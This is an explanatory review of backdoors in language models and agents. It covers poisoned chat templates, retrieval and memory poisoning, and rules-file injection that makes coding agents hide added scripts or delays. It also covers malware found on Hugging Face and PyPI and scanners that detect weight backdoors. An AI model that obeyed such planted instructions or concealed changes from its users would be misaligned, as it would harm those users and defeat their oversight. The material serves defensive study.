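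The attack had no useful effect on the smallest model when tested on film reviews, although it worked on that model in other tasks. Wang and colleagues attribute the higher rates of the strongest models to their following instructions better. If they are right, the attack becomes more reliable as models improve. The GPT-4o mini results need some caution. Outsiders can't edit the template of a model that OpenAI runs on its own servers, so the researchers put the same sentence into the system prompt instead. This showed that the model would follow the sentence, but not that an attacker could put it there.

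Performance on inputs without the trigger was mostly stable, except when the model Mistral-Small was used to detect spam. Its accuracy on messages without the trigger fell from 77.25% to 51.75%, while the attack's measured success rate was 99.75%. A model that gave every message the attacker's label would have 50% accuracy and a 100% attack success rate, so Mistral-Small was probably giving that label to almost every message, with or without the trigger.

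This kind of false activation can happen because the model reads the attacker's rule on every request and has to decide for itself whether the rule applies. Fogel, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, moved that decision into the template. If $T(m)$ is the text that the original template produces from a conversation $m$, their altered template produces

$$T'(m)=\begin{cases}\text{hidden instruction}+T(m) & \text{if the latest user message contains the trigger}\\ T(m) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

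When the trigger is present, the instruction appears ahead of the operator's system prompt, where models tend to give it the most weight. Otherwise, the model receives the same input as before, so its behaviour can't change.

Fogel and colleagues, at Fujitsu and the security company Pillar Security, tried this on eighteen models. The trigger reduced accuracy on factual questions from 90% to 15% on average. In a separate test, it made models include a web address of the attacker's choice in more than 80% of answers. They also ran 3,868 agent tasks from two security benchmarks, and none of the benchmarks' defences against prompt injection stopped the attack. Those defences look for instructions in what the user or a document supplies, so they never examine the instruction that the template adds separately.

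Model developers usually release weights at full precision, and volunteers then produce the compressed GGUF versions that many people run. A user who downloads one of these versions has to trust the volunteer as well as the developer. Fogel and colleagues found 3,130 distinct templates in the more than 1.8 million GGUF files that Hugging Face hosted as of April 2026.

In an earlier case, a flaw in a popular library for running GGUF models let a template execute arbitrary code on the user's machine. A sandbox, which confines a program to a few permitted operations, prevents this but not the backdoors that Fogel and colleagues built, because those use only the template's normal ability to add text.

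Hugging Face's automatic scans missed the altered templates in both studies. Wang and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to judge 40 altered templates, five times each. They report that it flagged a template in only 15 of the 200 judgments and never flagged 35 of the templates. An instruction to assign a certain label may not look harmful without information about the template's purpose. Comparing the file with the original developer's template would be a much easier test, since any added sentence would show up.

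### Records that an agent retrieves

Many applications keep a store of documents or past tasks and give the model only the entries relevant to the current request. To find them, an embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, called a vector, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. For a request $q$ and a stored entry $k$ with vectors $E(q)$ and $E(k)$, a common measure of similarity is

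$$\frac{E(q)\cdot E(k)}{\lVert E(q)\rVert\,\lVert E(k)\rVert}$$

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point in the same direction. The application inserts the few entries closest to the request into the model's input, often as examples to follow. If an attacker can plant an entry that is close to requests containing the trigger and far from all others, the retrieval system will detect the trigger and add the entry to the model's input only for those requests.

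Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) built the first backdoor of this kind for agents, *AgentPoison*. They used a computer search to find a short trigger phrase that would move any request containing it into an otherwise empty region of the vector space. They planted a few records containing the same phrase, each with an example of the harmful action. Requests with the trigger therefore land next to the planted records, while other requests still land among ordinary records.

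AgentPoison planted records in the stores that three agents retrieve from, with 20 for a driving agent, 4 for a question-answering agent and 2 for an agent that handles health records. These made up less than 0.1% of the store for the first two agents and about 0.3% for the third. When a request contained the trigger, all the retrieved records were planted ones in 81.2% of cases on average. The final harmful effect, such as a collision in the driving simulator, occurred in 62.6%. Performance on ordinary requests fell by less than one percentage point on average. The abstract gives a success rate above 80%, which matches the retrieval figure rather than the final one.

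Even the lower figure may be too high. One configuration of the health-records agent took the attacker's action in 21.5% of cases in which retrieval succeeded, yet the researchers recorded the final effect in 65.6% of cases. Some of those effects must have had another cause, perhaps the agent's ordinary mistakes, since this configuration got only 37.7% of its normal tasks right. The main results don't give a rate for the same effect in an agent without planted records, so we can't subtract that rate.

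The attack also assumes a lot of access. The attacker must be able to add records to the store. To design the trigger, they need to know the internals of an embedding model, although triggers designed for one embedding model often worked on others. They must also deliver the trigger, since an honest user is unlikely to type an odd phrase found by a computer search.

Some agents remove the first obstacle by writing to the store themselves. *MemoryDojo* (2026) describes an agent that updates its memory after every session. Let $M_t$ be the memory after session $t$, $x_t$ the user's request, and $\tau_t$ the full record of the session, including everything its tools returned. Then

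$$M_t=U(M_{t-1},\tau_t),\qquad c_{t+1}=\rho(M_t,x_{t+1})$$

$U$ is whatever process the agent uses to store its experience, and $\rho$ retrieves the memories $c_{t+1}$ that it will use in the next session. If an attacker tampers with one tool result, that result becomes part of $\tau_t$, may enter the memory, and can then return in later sessions. The attacker in this setup can't change the users' requests, the memory software or any later tool result. Controlling a single web page that the agent reads could be enough to carry out the attack.

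*BackdoorAgent* provides newer measurements, comparing seven existing attacks in one test system. The tasks were answering questions, writing code, using websites and simulated driving. The researchers grouped the attacks by whether they altered the agent's plan, the records it retrieved or what its tools returned. The table gives the average attack success rate for each model family. The abstract calls the GPT family's figures "trigger persistence", but the researchers calculated them as the share of triggered tasks in which the agent did what the attacker wanted.

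| Model family | Planning | Memory | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 43.6% | 78.0% | 60.3% |
| Claude | 10.4% | 54.8% | 23.1% |
| Gemini | 39.5% | 75.4% | 49.0% |
| Qwen | 35.4% | 55.5% | 54.5% |
| DeepSeek | 27.8% | 38.9% | 42.2% |

Memory was the weakest point in four of the five families. This makes sense because retrieved text can return repeatedly during a task, and applications often present it as an example to copy. But the averages depend heavily on the choice of attacks and tasks. When GPT-4o mini wrote code, one of the two tool attacks succeeded 86.7% of the time and the other 3.7%. AgentPoison's success rate in these tests ranged from 98.0% on coding tasks with GPT-4o mini to 16.4% on the same tasks with DeepSeek-V3.2.

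The averages also leave out the website tasks, where the ranking can reverse. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, the planning attack succeeded in 1.0% of coding tasks and 97.4% of website tasks. On the same model, the three memory attacks succeeded in 80% to 87% of coding tasks and in no website tasks. So an operator can't assume that the family average applies to their own agent, or that memory is always the most important part to protect.

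The test system inserted each attack by replacing one component with an altered version, so the rates apply only once an attacker controls the plan, the memory or the tool results. They do not measure how difficult it is to gain that control. The results show that attacks can be hard to detect from ordinary performance. One Qwen model carried out the attacker's action in 88.3% of triggered coding tasks while still solving 75.9% of them, compared with 78.5% without an attack.

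### Tool descriptions and project instructions

The harness usually gives an agent's model a plain-language description of each tool and advice on when to use it. Whoever writes the description could include a conditional instruction, such as to use this tool first for requests on a certain subject. The model reads all the descriptions together, so a poisoned one might also affect how it uses the other tools. The attacker has to publish or update a tool that an operator connects to the agent. The tool figures in *BackdoorAgent* don't measure this risk, because those attacks changed what the tools returned, not their descriptions.

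Coding agents also read instructions from files stored with a project. These files describe how the project is organised and what style of code to write. Developers share them on forums and copy them from public repositories, so a stranger may have written the instructions an agent follows.

Pillar Security demonstrated an attack through rules files in March 2025. According to SC Media's *How AI coding assistants could be compromised via rules file*, its researchers wrote a file that appeared to ask for good practice in web pages but also contained instructions that a human reader wouldn't see. When they asked the coding assistants Cursor and GitHub Copilot for a web page, both added a script from an outside source without mentioning it in their replies. The victim only had to adopt the file, perhaps from a forum or by accepting a proposed change to a shared project. The attacker didn't need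 an account on the victim's computer or the ability to run code there.

Cursor replied that the problem wasn't a vulnerability in its platform and that users were responsible for managing the risk. GitHub said that users are responsible for reviewing and accepting the code that Copilot suggests. GitHub's reply is somewhat convincing for the added script, which was visible in the finished page and which a careful reviewer could have found. It is less convincing for the hidden instructions, because users can't review text that their software doesn't display. The makers of that software are in a better position to fix this than individual users are.

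NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* demonstrates an attack that requires much more access, because the victim's project must depend on a malicious software library, which NVIDIA's security testers wrote. The library runs during the build (the step that turns source code into a working program) and checks whether it is running in the environment of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. If so, it writes an AGENTS.md file, which Codex treats as trusted guidance about the project. The agent's presence is the backdoor's trigger, so the library does nothing unusual on an ordinary developer's machine.

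The testers asked Codex to change the greeting in a very small program. A file planted in the project told Codex to add a five-minute delay to the program and to leave the delay out of its description of the changes. Codex added the delay. It had no internet access during the test, but this didn't prevent the attack because the instructions were already in the project.

NVIDIA says OpenAI acknowledged the report but concluded that the attack didn't significantly increase the risk beyond that of an already compromised dependency. That conclusion is largely right for this demonstration, because a malicious library that can write AGENTS.md can probably write to the program's source files too, so it could have added the delay without the agent's help. NVIDIA stresses that the attacker must already be able to run code in the build environment.

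The argument is weaker when the agent can do more than the library can. A build environment may be isolated and hold no passwords, while the agent working in it can propose changes to the main project, read other repositories or send messages. The planted file then gives the attacker indirect use of those permissions. An agent can also adapt a change to the surrounding code and present it as part of the work the developer requested, which is harder to do with a library written in advance. Once someone accepts that change, it stays in the project even if the developer later removes the library.

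NVIDIA didn't test an agent with such extra permissions, so its demonstration doesn't refute OpenAI's conclusion. Whether that conclusion holds elsewhere depends on how much authority an operator has given the agent. The conclusion doesn't apply to Pillar's attack, because that attacker starts out unable to run code.

### From a stored note to a tool call

These permissions combine in, for example, a hypothetical office assistant that books meeting rooms and consults a shared store of notes about past bookings. An employee adds a note that meetings in the Maple Room should have the word "plants" in their title, to remind people to water the plants there. This note is harmless, but a malicious one could reach the assistant in the same way. The trigger is a request for the Maple Room, which an honest colleague will eventually make.

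| Step | What happens | Permission that makes it possible |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | The employee saves the note, and the store computes its vector | The employee may write to a store that other people's assistants use |
| Request | A colleague asks the assistant to book the Maple Room for Tuesday | The colleague may use the assistant, and doesn't need to know about the note |
| Retrieval | The search returns the three closest notes, including the planted one | The assistant may read notes that its current user didn't write |
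| Decision | The model reads the notes with the request and outputs a booking titled "Team meeting, plants" | The application lets retrieved text influence what the model does, as well as what it knows |
| Tool call | The harness checks the format and creates the calendar entry | The assistant may write to the colleague's calendar without asking for confirmation |

If the colleague asks for the Oak Room, the search returns other notes and the title does not change. The employee who planted the note needed only the first permission in the table. The later steps used access that the colleague and the operator had granted for ordinary work, including permission to write to a calendar that the employee may not be able to see.

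## Backdoors and malicious code found in public use

Criminals already use some of these methods. In cases investigators described between February 2025 and November 2026, attackers put conventional malicious code into model repositories and software packages, or rewrote the text around a model. None of the incident reports describes a malicious backdoor in the weights of a deployed model. Attackers may rarely make such backdoors, or defenders may be unable to detect them.

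### Malicious files on Hugging Face

In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs reported two models on Hugging Face whose files opened a reverse shell, a connection through which an outsider can run commands on the victim's machine. Both used Python's pickle format, so the code ran when someone loaded the model. According to Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025), the uploader got past PickleScan, the platform's scanner, by using an unusual compression format and corrupting the pickle data after the malicious instructions. Python ran those instructions before it reached the error, while the scanner reported the error but missed the dangerous functions.

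Screenshots of their pages suggest the models stayed online for more than eight months. Hugging Face then removed them and improved its scanner. Karlo Zanki of ReversingLabs thought they looked like a test of a new technique, partly because the uploader hadn't imitated a popular model. The compression also stopped PyTorch's standard loading function from opening the files, which made them poorly suited to tricking users. The case is therefore better evidence of a gap in scanning than of an attack on the public.

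*Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a criminal attack that imitated Privacy Filter, an open model OpenAI had just released to remove personal information from text. The attacker copied the model's description into a repository with a similar name and told visitors to run a script to start the model. On Windows, the script fetched a program that stole browser data, Discord accounts and cryptocurrency wallets. The security company HiddenLayer identified the fake on 7 May 2026, and Hugging Face disabled it. HiddenLayer also found six more repositories with a similar script, several of them named after well-known models.

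The fake repository reached the top of the platform's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer's report, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI*, judged that these figures "were almost certainly artificially inflated" to make the repository look trustworthy. Attackers can therefore inflate the download counts that people use to estimate the damage. Downloading the files also did no harm until the visitor ran the script.

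### The scan of November 2026

*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November. The scan found five malicious models from two accounts, or about one in 650,000 repositories.

The account Mir2k offered two "uncensored" models in the GGUF format. The attacker had appended a Windows program to each file, after the weights. Software that runs GGUF models reads only the parts the file's header lists, so the models loaded and worked normally. Gigazine's *Hugging Faceで配布されている「無検閲モデル」にマルウェアが仕込まれていたという報告* dates the uploads to 14 and 16 November. At that point nothing in the files would start the program. On 26 November the attacker changed the chat templates so that the models would begin every answer with a command to extract and run the program.

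Users infected their computers only by running the command, not by chatting with the model, according to the Russian article *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026). The program then sent the attacker their saved browser passwords, keystrokes, screenshots and webcam pictures. It also mined cryptocurrency while the computer was idle.

The second account, timdedid, offered three models with no hidden program. When the user's message contained a trigger phrase, the models' templates inserted a fake system instruction for an agent with terminal access to download and run a script. Düzgün could not establish what the script contained. Fogel and colleagues had tested the same design in the laboratory. Of the cases here, this one is the most similar to the experimental backdoors because it needed a trigger, whereas the Mir2k models printed their command in every answer.

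Three news articles repeat these findings, but all of them depend on Düzgün's work. Writing in Hong Kong, 黃 adds in *免費本地AI藏致命木馬* that Hugging Face removed all five models after receiving a report. If so, the platform presumably found the evidence convincing, though a second laboratory's analysis of the files would be stronger support. Düzgün published file signatures and an open-source scanning tool, so anyone who kept a copy of the models can check the claim. These five models were probably malicious, but there is less reason to be confident that they were the only ones, since one researcher's tool can find only the kinds of tampering it was built to detect.

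The title of Düzgün's article mentions more than 2,400 victims, but the article notes that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. One person may download a model several times. The total was 2,428 on 27 November and, by 黃's account, reached 2,807 before the models were removed on 29 November. The Mir2k templates had been active for only about a day at the first count, so anyone who had downloaded those models earlier and not updated them had a dormant program and a harmless template. Later users could be infected only if they were on Windows and ran the command. The timdedid models could infect a user only if they ran in an agent with a terminal and the user typed the phrase. None of the four accounts reports a confirmed infection.

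The result also depends on what counts as a malicious model. At the end of November, the security company JFrog found 3,501 Hugging Face pages that advertised cheats for the game Roblox and led visitors through GitHub to password-stealing software. According to TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages*, the attackers also created at least 201 model repositories, some with fake pages and others empty. They exploited the platform's reputation without altering any model. Most of this activity came after Düzgün's scan, and a count of altered models should exclude it anyway.

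### Microsoft's agent framework

Agent-framework is Microsoft's open-source toolkit for building agents, which programmers install from PyPI, the public index of Python packages. On 17 November 2026, someone published two malicious versions there. IT-Administrator's *Microsoft-Paket auf PyPI stiehlt Zugangsdaten* notes that both came from Microsoft's genuine account, so a user who checked the package's name and publisher would have found nothing wrong.

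The attacker had added a small file that Python processes whenever it starts, so the malicious code ran when someone started Python on any machine with the package installed, even if no program there used the framework. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* explains that users would have noticed nothing because both versions still relied on the genuine core package, which kept their agents working. The code collected passwords and access keys from credential files and from the settings of up to 300 other running processes. It also requested new access tokens from Microsoft's cloud service and the machine's build system, then sent everything to an outside address, disguised as routine usage data.

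Several security companies spotted the releases quickly. TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* reports that PyPI blocked the first version after 31 minutes. Two minutes later the attacker, who evidently still had permission to publish, released a second version that was harder to spot, and PyPI removed it after about eight minutes. Infobae's *Una herramienta de Microsoft escondía malware capaz de robar claves de GitHub* (2026) reports that researchers suspect someone gained access to a publishing account, though how is unknown. ENTER.CO's *agent-framework, el paquete de Microsoft en PyPI que robó credenciales* reports that nobody has linked the attack to a known campaign. Microsoft closed the project's source repository as a precaution and, according to the Finnish outlet ETN, could not say at the end of November when it would reopen.

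The package's nearly 200,000 monthly downloads, often mentioned in news reports, include every version, and most versions are clean. TechRadar used the average daily rate to estimate that users downloaded the malicious versions about 150 times. Those two versions were online for a total of 39 minutes, which at the same rate would give closer to 190 downloads. Both numbers are guesses, because downloads vary through the day and an automated server may install the same package repeatedly. No report names a victim. The security company StepSecurity also cautions that the code only requested new tokens, and nobody has confirmed that any service issued them.

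### Why a stolen build identity opens other systems

The requests for new tokens could have been the most damaging part of the attack. Many companies have a build system, a set of servers that automatically test, package and publish their software. A build job needs access to other systems, such as the company's cloud account or a package index. Some companies store a long-lasting password for this. Others have the build service issue a signed statement of which project the job belongs to, which the job exchanges with the cloud provider for a short-lived token.

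This leaves no permanent password to steal, but a malicious package that the job installs runs as part of the job, so it can request the same signed statement and exchange it for the same token. The cloud provider accepts the request because it comes from a build system the provider trusts. Even if the token lasts only minutes, the package can use it immediately. Eric Paulsen of the software company Coder told Help Net Security that such a build system "is itself a credential", so replacing the stored passwords afterwards doesn't shut the attacker out.

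The job's permissions determine what the attacker can do next. A job that deploys an online service may let the attacker change that service or read its database passwords. A job that publishes packages may let them publish a malicious version of the company's own software. Customers then install that version, some of them in their own build systems, where the attacker can repeat the process.

Attackers completed such a chain in May 2026. According to the SANS Internet Storm Center, they stole credentials on 11 May through TanStack, a popular family of JavaScript packages. On 18 May they used those credentials to publish a malicious version of Nx Console, a code editor extension, which they then used to breach GitHub. None of the reports on agent-framework describes a similar second step, but the tokens it requested could have made one possible.

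### Durable Task

The day after the malicious Nx Console release, attackers compromised another official Microsoft package, Durable Task, which helps programmers run long workflows reliably and contains no language model. The package has more than 400,000 downloads a month. Kurmi (2026), in *Microsoft's durabletask PyPI Package Compromised in Supply Chain Attack*, describes three malicious versions that the attacker uploaded within 35 minutes on 19 May. The added code ran when a program loaded the package, and only on Linux, so it was aimed at servers more than at programmers' laptops.

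The malicious code downloaded a larger program that collected cloud credentials, tried to unlock password managers and read the settings of AI tools such as Claude Desktop and Cursor. The program could use the stolen credentials to copy itself to other machines in the same cloud account. On computers with Israeli or Iranian settings, it had a one-in-six chance of deleting every file. Amazon's security service published a warning 28 minutes after the first upload. Microsoft confirmed the compromise and withdrew the compromised versions about 1 hour 45 minutes after that upload. Nobody has published a count of affected machines.

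Accounts of how the attacker got in differ but may be compatible. Kurmi found that no build job had run that day, so the attacker must have uploaded the versions directly with a stolen publishing token or a maintainer's account. Snyk's *Embedded Malicious Code Affecting durabletask package* (2026) suggests that the attacker first took over a GitHub account and extracted the token from secrets stored with the project. Kurmi also links the attack to a criminal group called TeamPCP, because the program used a server address known from the group's earlier attacks. Aikido, another security company, suspected the same group but said it couldn't be sure.

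On 5 June someone used the same contributor's account to plant files in the source code repository for Durable Task. The files would steal credentials when a programmer opened the project in one of several coding tools. In Claude Code and Gemini CLI, a settings file made the harness run a malicious program when a session began. In Cursor, a rules file contained an instruction for the agent to run the program. Pillar Security had demonstrated this kind of attack 15 months earlier.

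The number of projects affected in June is unclear. StepSecurity counted 73 Microsoft repositories that GitHub disabled in an automated sweep lasting 105 seconds. 404 Media's *Microsoft Hacked to Deliver Malware to Claude and Gemini Users* reported that Microsoft had shut down more than 70 of its own repositories and that the exact extent of the breach was unclear. Ars Technica's *For the 2nd time in weeks, Microsoft packages laced with credential stealer* (Goodin, 2026) referred to 73 infected packages. However, users install packages, whereas repositories hold a project's source code, and an automated sweep can disable clean repositories along with infected ones. The evidence supports three versions of one malicious package in May and 73 disabled repositories in June, an unknown number of which contained the planted files.

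Attackers also compromised Mistral AI's software during the same wave. Tom's Hardware reported on 12 May that Microsoft was investigating a malicious version of the package that programmers use to connect to the company's models. The attackers had added code to the package, but the report doesn't suggest that they tampered with the models.

### An email tool that copied every message

The best-known malicious tool for agents is postmark-mcp, from September 2025. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting models to tools, and Postmark is a company that delivers email for other businesses. According to ITPro's *A malicious MCP server is silently stealing user emails*, a developer copied the code for Postmark's own MCP tool from GitHub and published it under the same name on npm, the public index of JavaScript packages. Postmark had not published its tool on npm, so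 users there had no official version to compare with the copy.

The developer released 15 harmless versions, and a company that carefully reviewed one of them would have been right to approve it. Version 1.0.16 added one line that sent a hidden copy of every email, including any invoices and password-reset links, to the developer's address. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates this version to 17 September. The agent used the tool correctly and had the user's permission to send email, so checks on the model's behaviour would have found nothing wrong. Like the attacker behind the Mir2k models, the developer waited until people had adopted a working product before making it harmful.

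The security company Koi found the change when its software flagged the package's behaviour. After Koi contacted the developer, the package disappeared from npm, but installed copies continued to forward email. Postmark treats the theft as fact, and it is the clearest harm among the AI-related cases, though its scale is much less certain. ThaiCERT reports 1,643 downloads of the package but does not separate the malicious version from the harmless ones. Koi estimated from weekly download counts that 3,000 to 15,000 emails were exposed, but Expert Insights' *AI-Assistant MCP Downloaded 1,500 Times Per Week Found Stealing Emails* notes that the real number is unknown and may be smaller.

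### How these cases differ from the experiments

Most of these attacks would have worked in much the same way if the victim had never run a language model.

| Case | What the attacker altered | What a model had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Fake Privacy Filter | A script supplied with the model | Nothing |
| Mir2k models | The end of the model file and the chat template | Print a command for a person to run |
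| timdedid models | The chat template | Recognise nothing, but obey an inserted instruction to run a script |
| Agent-framework | A startup file in the package | Nothing |
| Durable Task, May | The package's code | Nothing |
| Durable Task, June | Settings and rules files in the source repository | Nothing in Claude Code or Gemini CLI; obey the rules file in Cursor |
| postmark-mcp | One line of the tool's code | Send an email through the tool, as the user wanted |

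In three of the cases, the attacker needed a model to follow altered text, and the rest were software implants. The model weights could have been clean in all of them. Laboratory researchers have mostly studied backdoored weights running on clean software. Help Net Security reports that Microsoft has not observed attackers using its weight-editing technique, Lazarus, and none of the other sources reports a confirmed malicious backdoor in deployed weights.

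Attackers have practical reasons to prefer conventional malicious code to backdoors in model weights. The agent-framework attacker could start collecting passwords as soon as someone installed the package and started Python, whereas a weight backdoor would have stayed inactive until someone's agent encountered the trigger. Weight backdoors are probably a poor choice at present for criminals who want credentials quickly, but a government that wanted lasting access to one organisation might still choose them.

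### Why so few sightings prove little

The public record is also biased towards attacks that investigators know how to find. Malicious code must contain instructions that a computer can run, and it usually contacts an outside address. Security companies look for both signs and check new packages within minutes of their release, but they still miss some malicious code. Düzgün found that antivirus programs did not detect the compressed program in one of the Mir2k files.

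A learned backdoor is stored in the model's weights and contains no code that a scanner could find. Düzgün's tool examines templates and hidden data without running the model, so a model with poisoned weights and a normal template would pass. The tool can also clean an infected file, but the cleaned copy keeps the original weights, including any backdoor in them. The scan of 3.27 million repositories therefore provides almost no information about how many contain weight backdoors.

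A calculation with invented numbers shows how large this bias could be. Suppose that attackers have published 100 malicious files and 1,000 models with backdoored weights, and that investigators catch half of the files but only one in 10,000 of the weight backdoors. The expected numbers of discoveries are

$$100\times 0.5=50,\qquad 1{,}000\times 0.0001=0.1$$

The public would hear of about 50 malicious files and most likely no weight backdoors, even though weight backdoors were ten times as common. The real detection rates are unknown, so nobody can calculate the true numbers from the published cases.

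Microsoft announced a scanner for backdoors in model weights in February 2026. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) says that it needs the model's files and works best on backdoors with a fixed output. Outsiders therefore cannot use it on a model offered only as an online service. None of the sources reports results from running such a scanner across a public repository, which would be the nearest equivalent of Düzgün's search.

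Investigators might also fail to recognise a weight backdoor when it activates. A false answer looks like the mistakes that clean models make, and a harmful command could have come from a prompt injection on a page the agent had read. Microsoft adds that accidental faults in a model or its pipeline can produce backdoor-like behaviour. To confirm an attack, someone would need to reproduce the behaviour, trace it to the weights and find evidence, such as the poisoned training data, that a person had planted it deliberately. In the agent-framework case, by contrast, researchers could read the attacker's code and see where it sent the passwords.

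## Tests of methods that detect backdoored models

Nobody can say how common backdoors in model weights are without a reliable way to detect them. Researchers test a detector on clean models and on models they have backdoored themselves, then count how many backdoored models it finds and how many clean ones it wrongly flags. The choice of method depends on what the defender has access to. Some methods need only the ability to send prompts, while others need the model's weights, the weights from before someone adapted the model, or the training data.

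### Testing with prompts alone

A benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with known answers, measures only clean performance unless a task happens to contain the trigger. Adding more tasks of the same kind won't help. Trying random phrases is also hopeless, because even a modest language model vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows more than $10^{22}$ five-token triggers.

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and compared them with models trained on the same data without the poison. Average scores on four benchmarks of knowledge, common sense and truthfulness differed by at most about 2.5%. The only individual benchmark with larger shifts was TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. Its scores changed by up to 10%, falling in models with a backdoor that switches off refusals and rising in models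 with one that makes answers negative.

Hughes and colleagues suggest that a defender could treat an abnormal TruthfulQA score as a sign of tampering. But they could recognise the shift only because they had a clean control for each model, which the defender they describe lacks. Without one, the defender would struggle to tell such a shift from the ordinary effects of fine-tuning.

ICLScan, a 2025 method, goes beyond benchmarks but still needs only prompts. The tester puts examples of a made-up backdoor into the prompt and measures how readily the model adopts it, because models that already have a backdoor tend to pick up another more easily. The tester must know the real payload. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found that ICLScan detected 13 of 36 backdoored models when given the exact payload and none when given less information.

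*Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a post on the forum LessWrong, claims that every defender needs to know the attacker's objective because a model contains countless harmless rules that resemble backdoors. For example, an instruction to reply in Spanish changes the model's output as sharply as a trigger would. A search for every such rule would therefore produce many false alarms. The post also argues that a good backdoor leaves no trace until its trigger appears. The first argument is convincing, but the second is too strong for a defender who has the weights, because poisoned training can leave traces that are detectable without the trigger.

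### Reconstructing a trigger from the weights

The scanner that Microsoft announced in February 2026 uses one of these traces. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and Bullwinkel and colleagues found that their backdoored models reproduced poisoned examples more often and more accurately than clean ones. The scanner doesn't need the training data and doesn't train or alter the model.

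The scanner first gives the model only the marker that normally precedes a user's message, and the model continues with text that often resembles its fine-tuning data. The scanner does this 510 times, varying how the model chooses its tokens. In the tests, 42% to 95% of the outputs contained the trigger, depending on the model and the backdoor.

The scanner then applies a technique that biologists use to find recurring patterns in DNA. It groups similar outputs and picks out short strings that appear in at least a third of a group. It then joins overlapping strings into longer fragments and keeps those from the largest group.

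The scanner cuts these fragments into candidate phrases of two, five or ten tokens. It puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts and measures three effects. One involves attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token influences the processing of the others. A trigger tends to have little influence on how the model processes the rest of the prompt, as if the model were handling it separately. A trigger also makes the output more predictable, and makes the model's usual answer unlikely. For a candidate $x$ and a set of prompts $P$, the scanner combines the three measurements into one score:

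$$L(x)=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\big[\gamma L_{\text{attention}}(x,p)+\delta L_{\text{entropy}}(x,p)+\zeta L_{\text{divergence}}(x,p)\big]$$

Entropy measures how unpredictable the output is, and divergence measures how likely the usual answer remains. The constants $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ set the weight of each part of the score. A low score is suspicious, so the scanner keeps the ten lowest-scoring candidates.

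Finally, the scanner checks whether any of the ten candidates changes the model's behavior. If the payload is a fixed sentence, the scanner asks the model 24 unrelated questions with and without each candidate. The answers normally differ from one another, so a candidate that makes them almost identical has probably set off a backdoor. The scanner measures the similarity of the answers on a scale from 0 to 1 and flags the model if a candidate changes it by more than 0.5. For payloads that insert security flaws into code, it flags the model if a candidate at least doubles the share of vulnerable programs.

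Bullwinkel and colleagues tested their scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. They poisoned 45 of the models themselves and downloaded the other two. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models whose payload was a fixed hostile sentence and five of the six whose payload was insecure code. The table compares it with two other methods on most of the fixed-sentence models. One of those methods, BAIT, tries to reconstruct the payload by looking for sequences in which each token strongly predicts the next.

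| Model | Backdoored versions | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-270M | 6 | 83% | Unfinished after 24 hours | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

BAIT's percentages don't match whole numbers out of 6 or 12, so the researchers may have counted its results differently. They also ran the comparison themselves, on models they had built, and both rival methods did worse than their inventors had claimed.

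In three of the five fixed-sentence misses, the scanner's best candidate was a piece of the payload, which the model had also memorised. In the other two, the fragments the scanner kept did not include the trigger. Some successes depended on models responding to text other than the exact trigger. For one Llama model, the best candidate shared little more than a punctuation mark with the real trigger, yet it set off the payload every time.

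The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, although one came close to the threshold because a harmless phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers unusually similar. Thirteen models are too few to show that false alarms are rare, because a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13.

### What the scanner might miss

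The poisoned models were probably easier to scan than many real ones would be. In the fixed-sentence dataset, half of the roughly 2,600 training examples contained the trigger. All the backdoors came from fine-tuning. A model poisoned by a few hundred documents in a huge pretraining corpus might be much less likely to reproduce those documents when given only a chat marker.

Broader triggers may also leave less text to recover. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind the scanner's first step on a backdoor that responds to obsessive writing about Harry Potter. Of 512 samples that the model generated without a prompt, only one had anything to do with the backdoor. It was related to the trigger but would not have set off the backdoor. The paper's own detection method ranked it second, between two meaningless strings of numbers. This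 test covered only the sampling step, so the complete scanner might have done better.

Bullwinkel and colleagues emphasise that their method assumes no knowledge of the payload. That is true of the first steps, but they used different final tests, and different constants in the score, for insecure code and for a fixed sentence. A user who expected neither payload would have to decide what change in behaviour to measure. Both tests might miss a trigger that made an agent leak a file, for example.

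Microsoft adds that the scanner may miss triggers that owners insert to identify copies of their models. The company says it has not tried the scanner on models that handle images or sound, and it recommends using the scanner as one part of a wider defence.

### Searching for a known kind of harm

Bullwinkel and colleagues designed both the scanner and most of the backdoors it had to find. The US government's TrojAI programme used a stricter test, in which the people building the detectors didn't know what the evaluators had planted. *ToxScreen* offers a public collection of models for comparing detectors, although its first tests were not blind.

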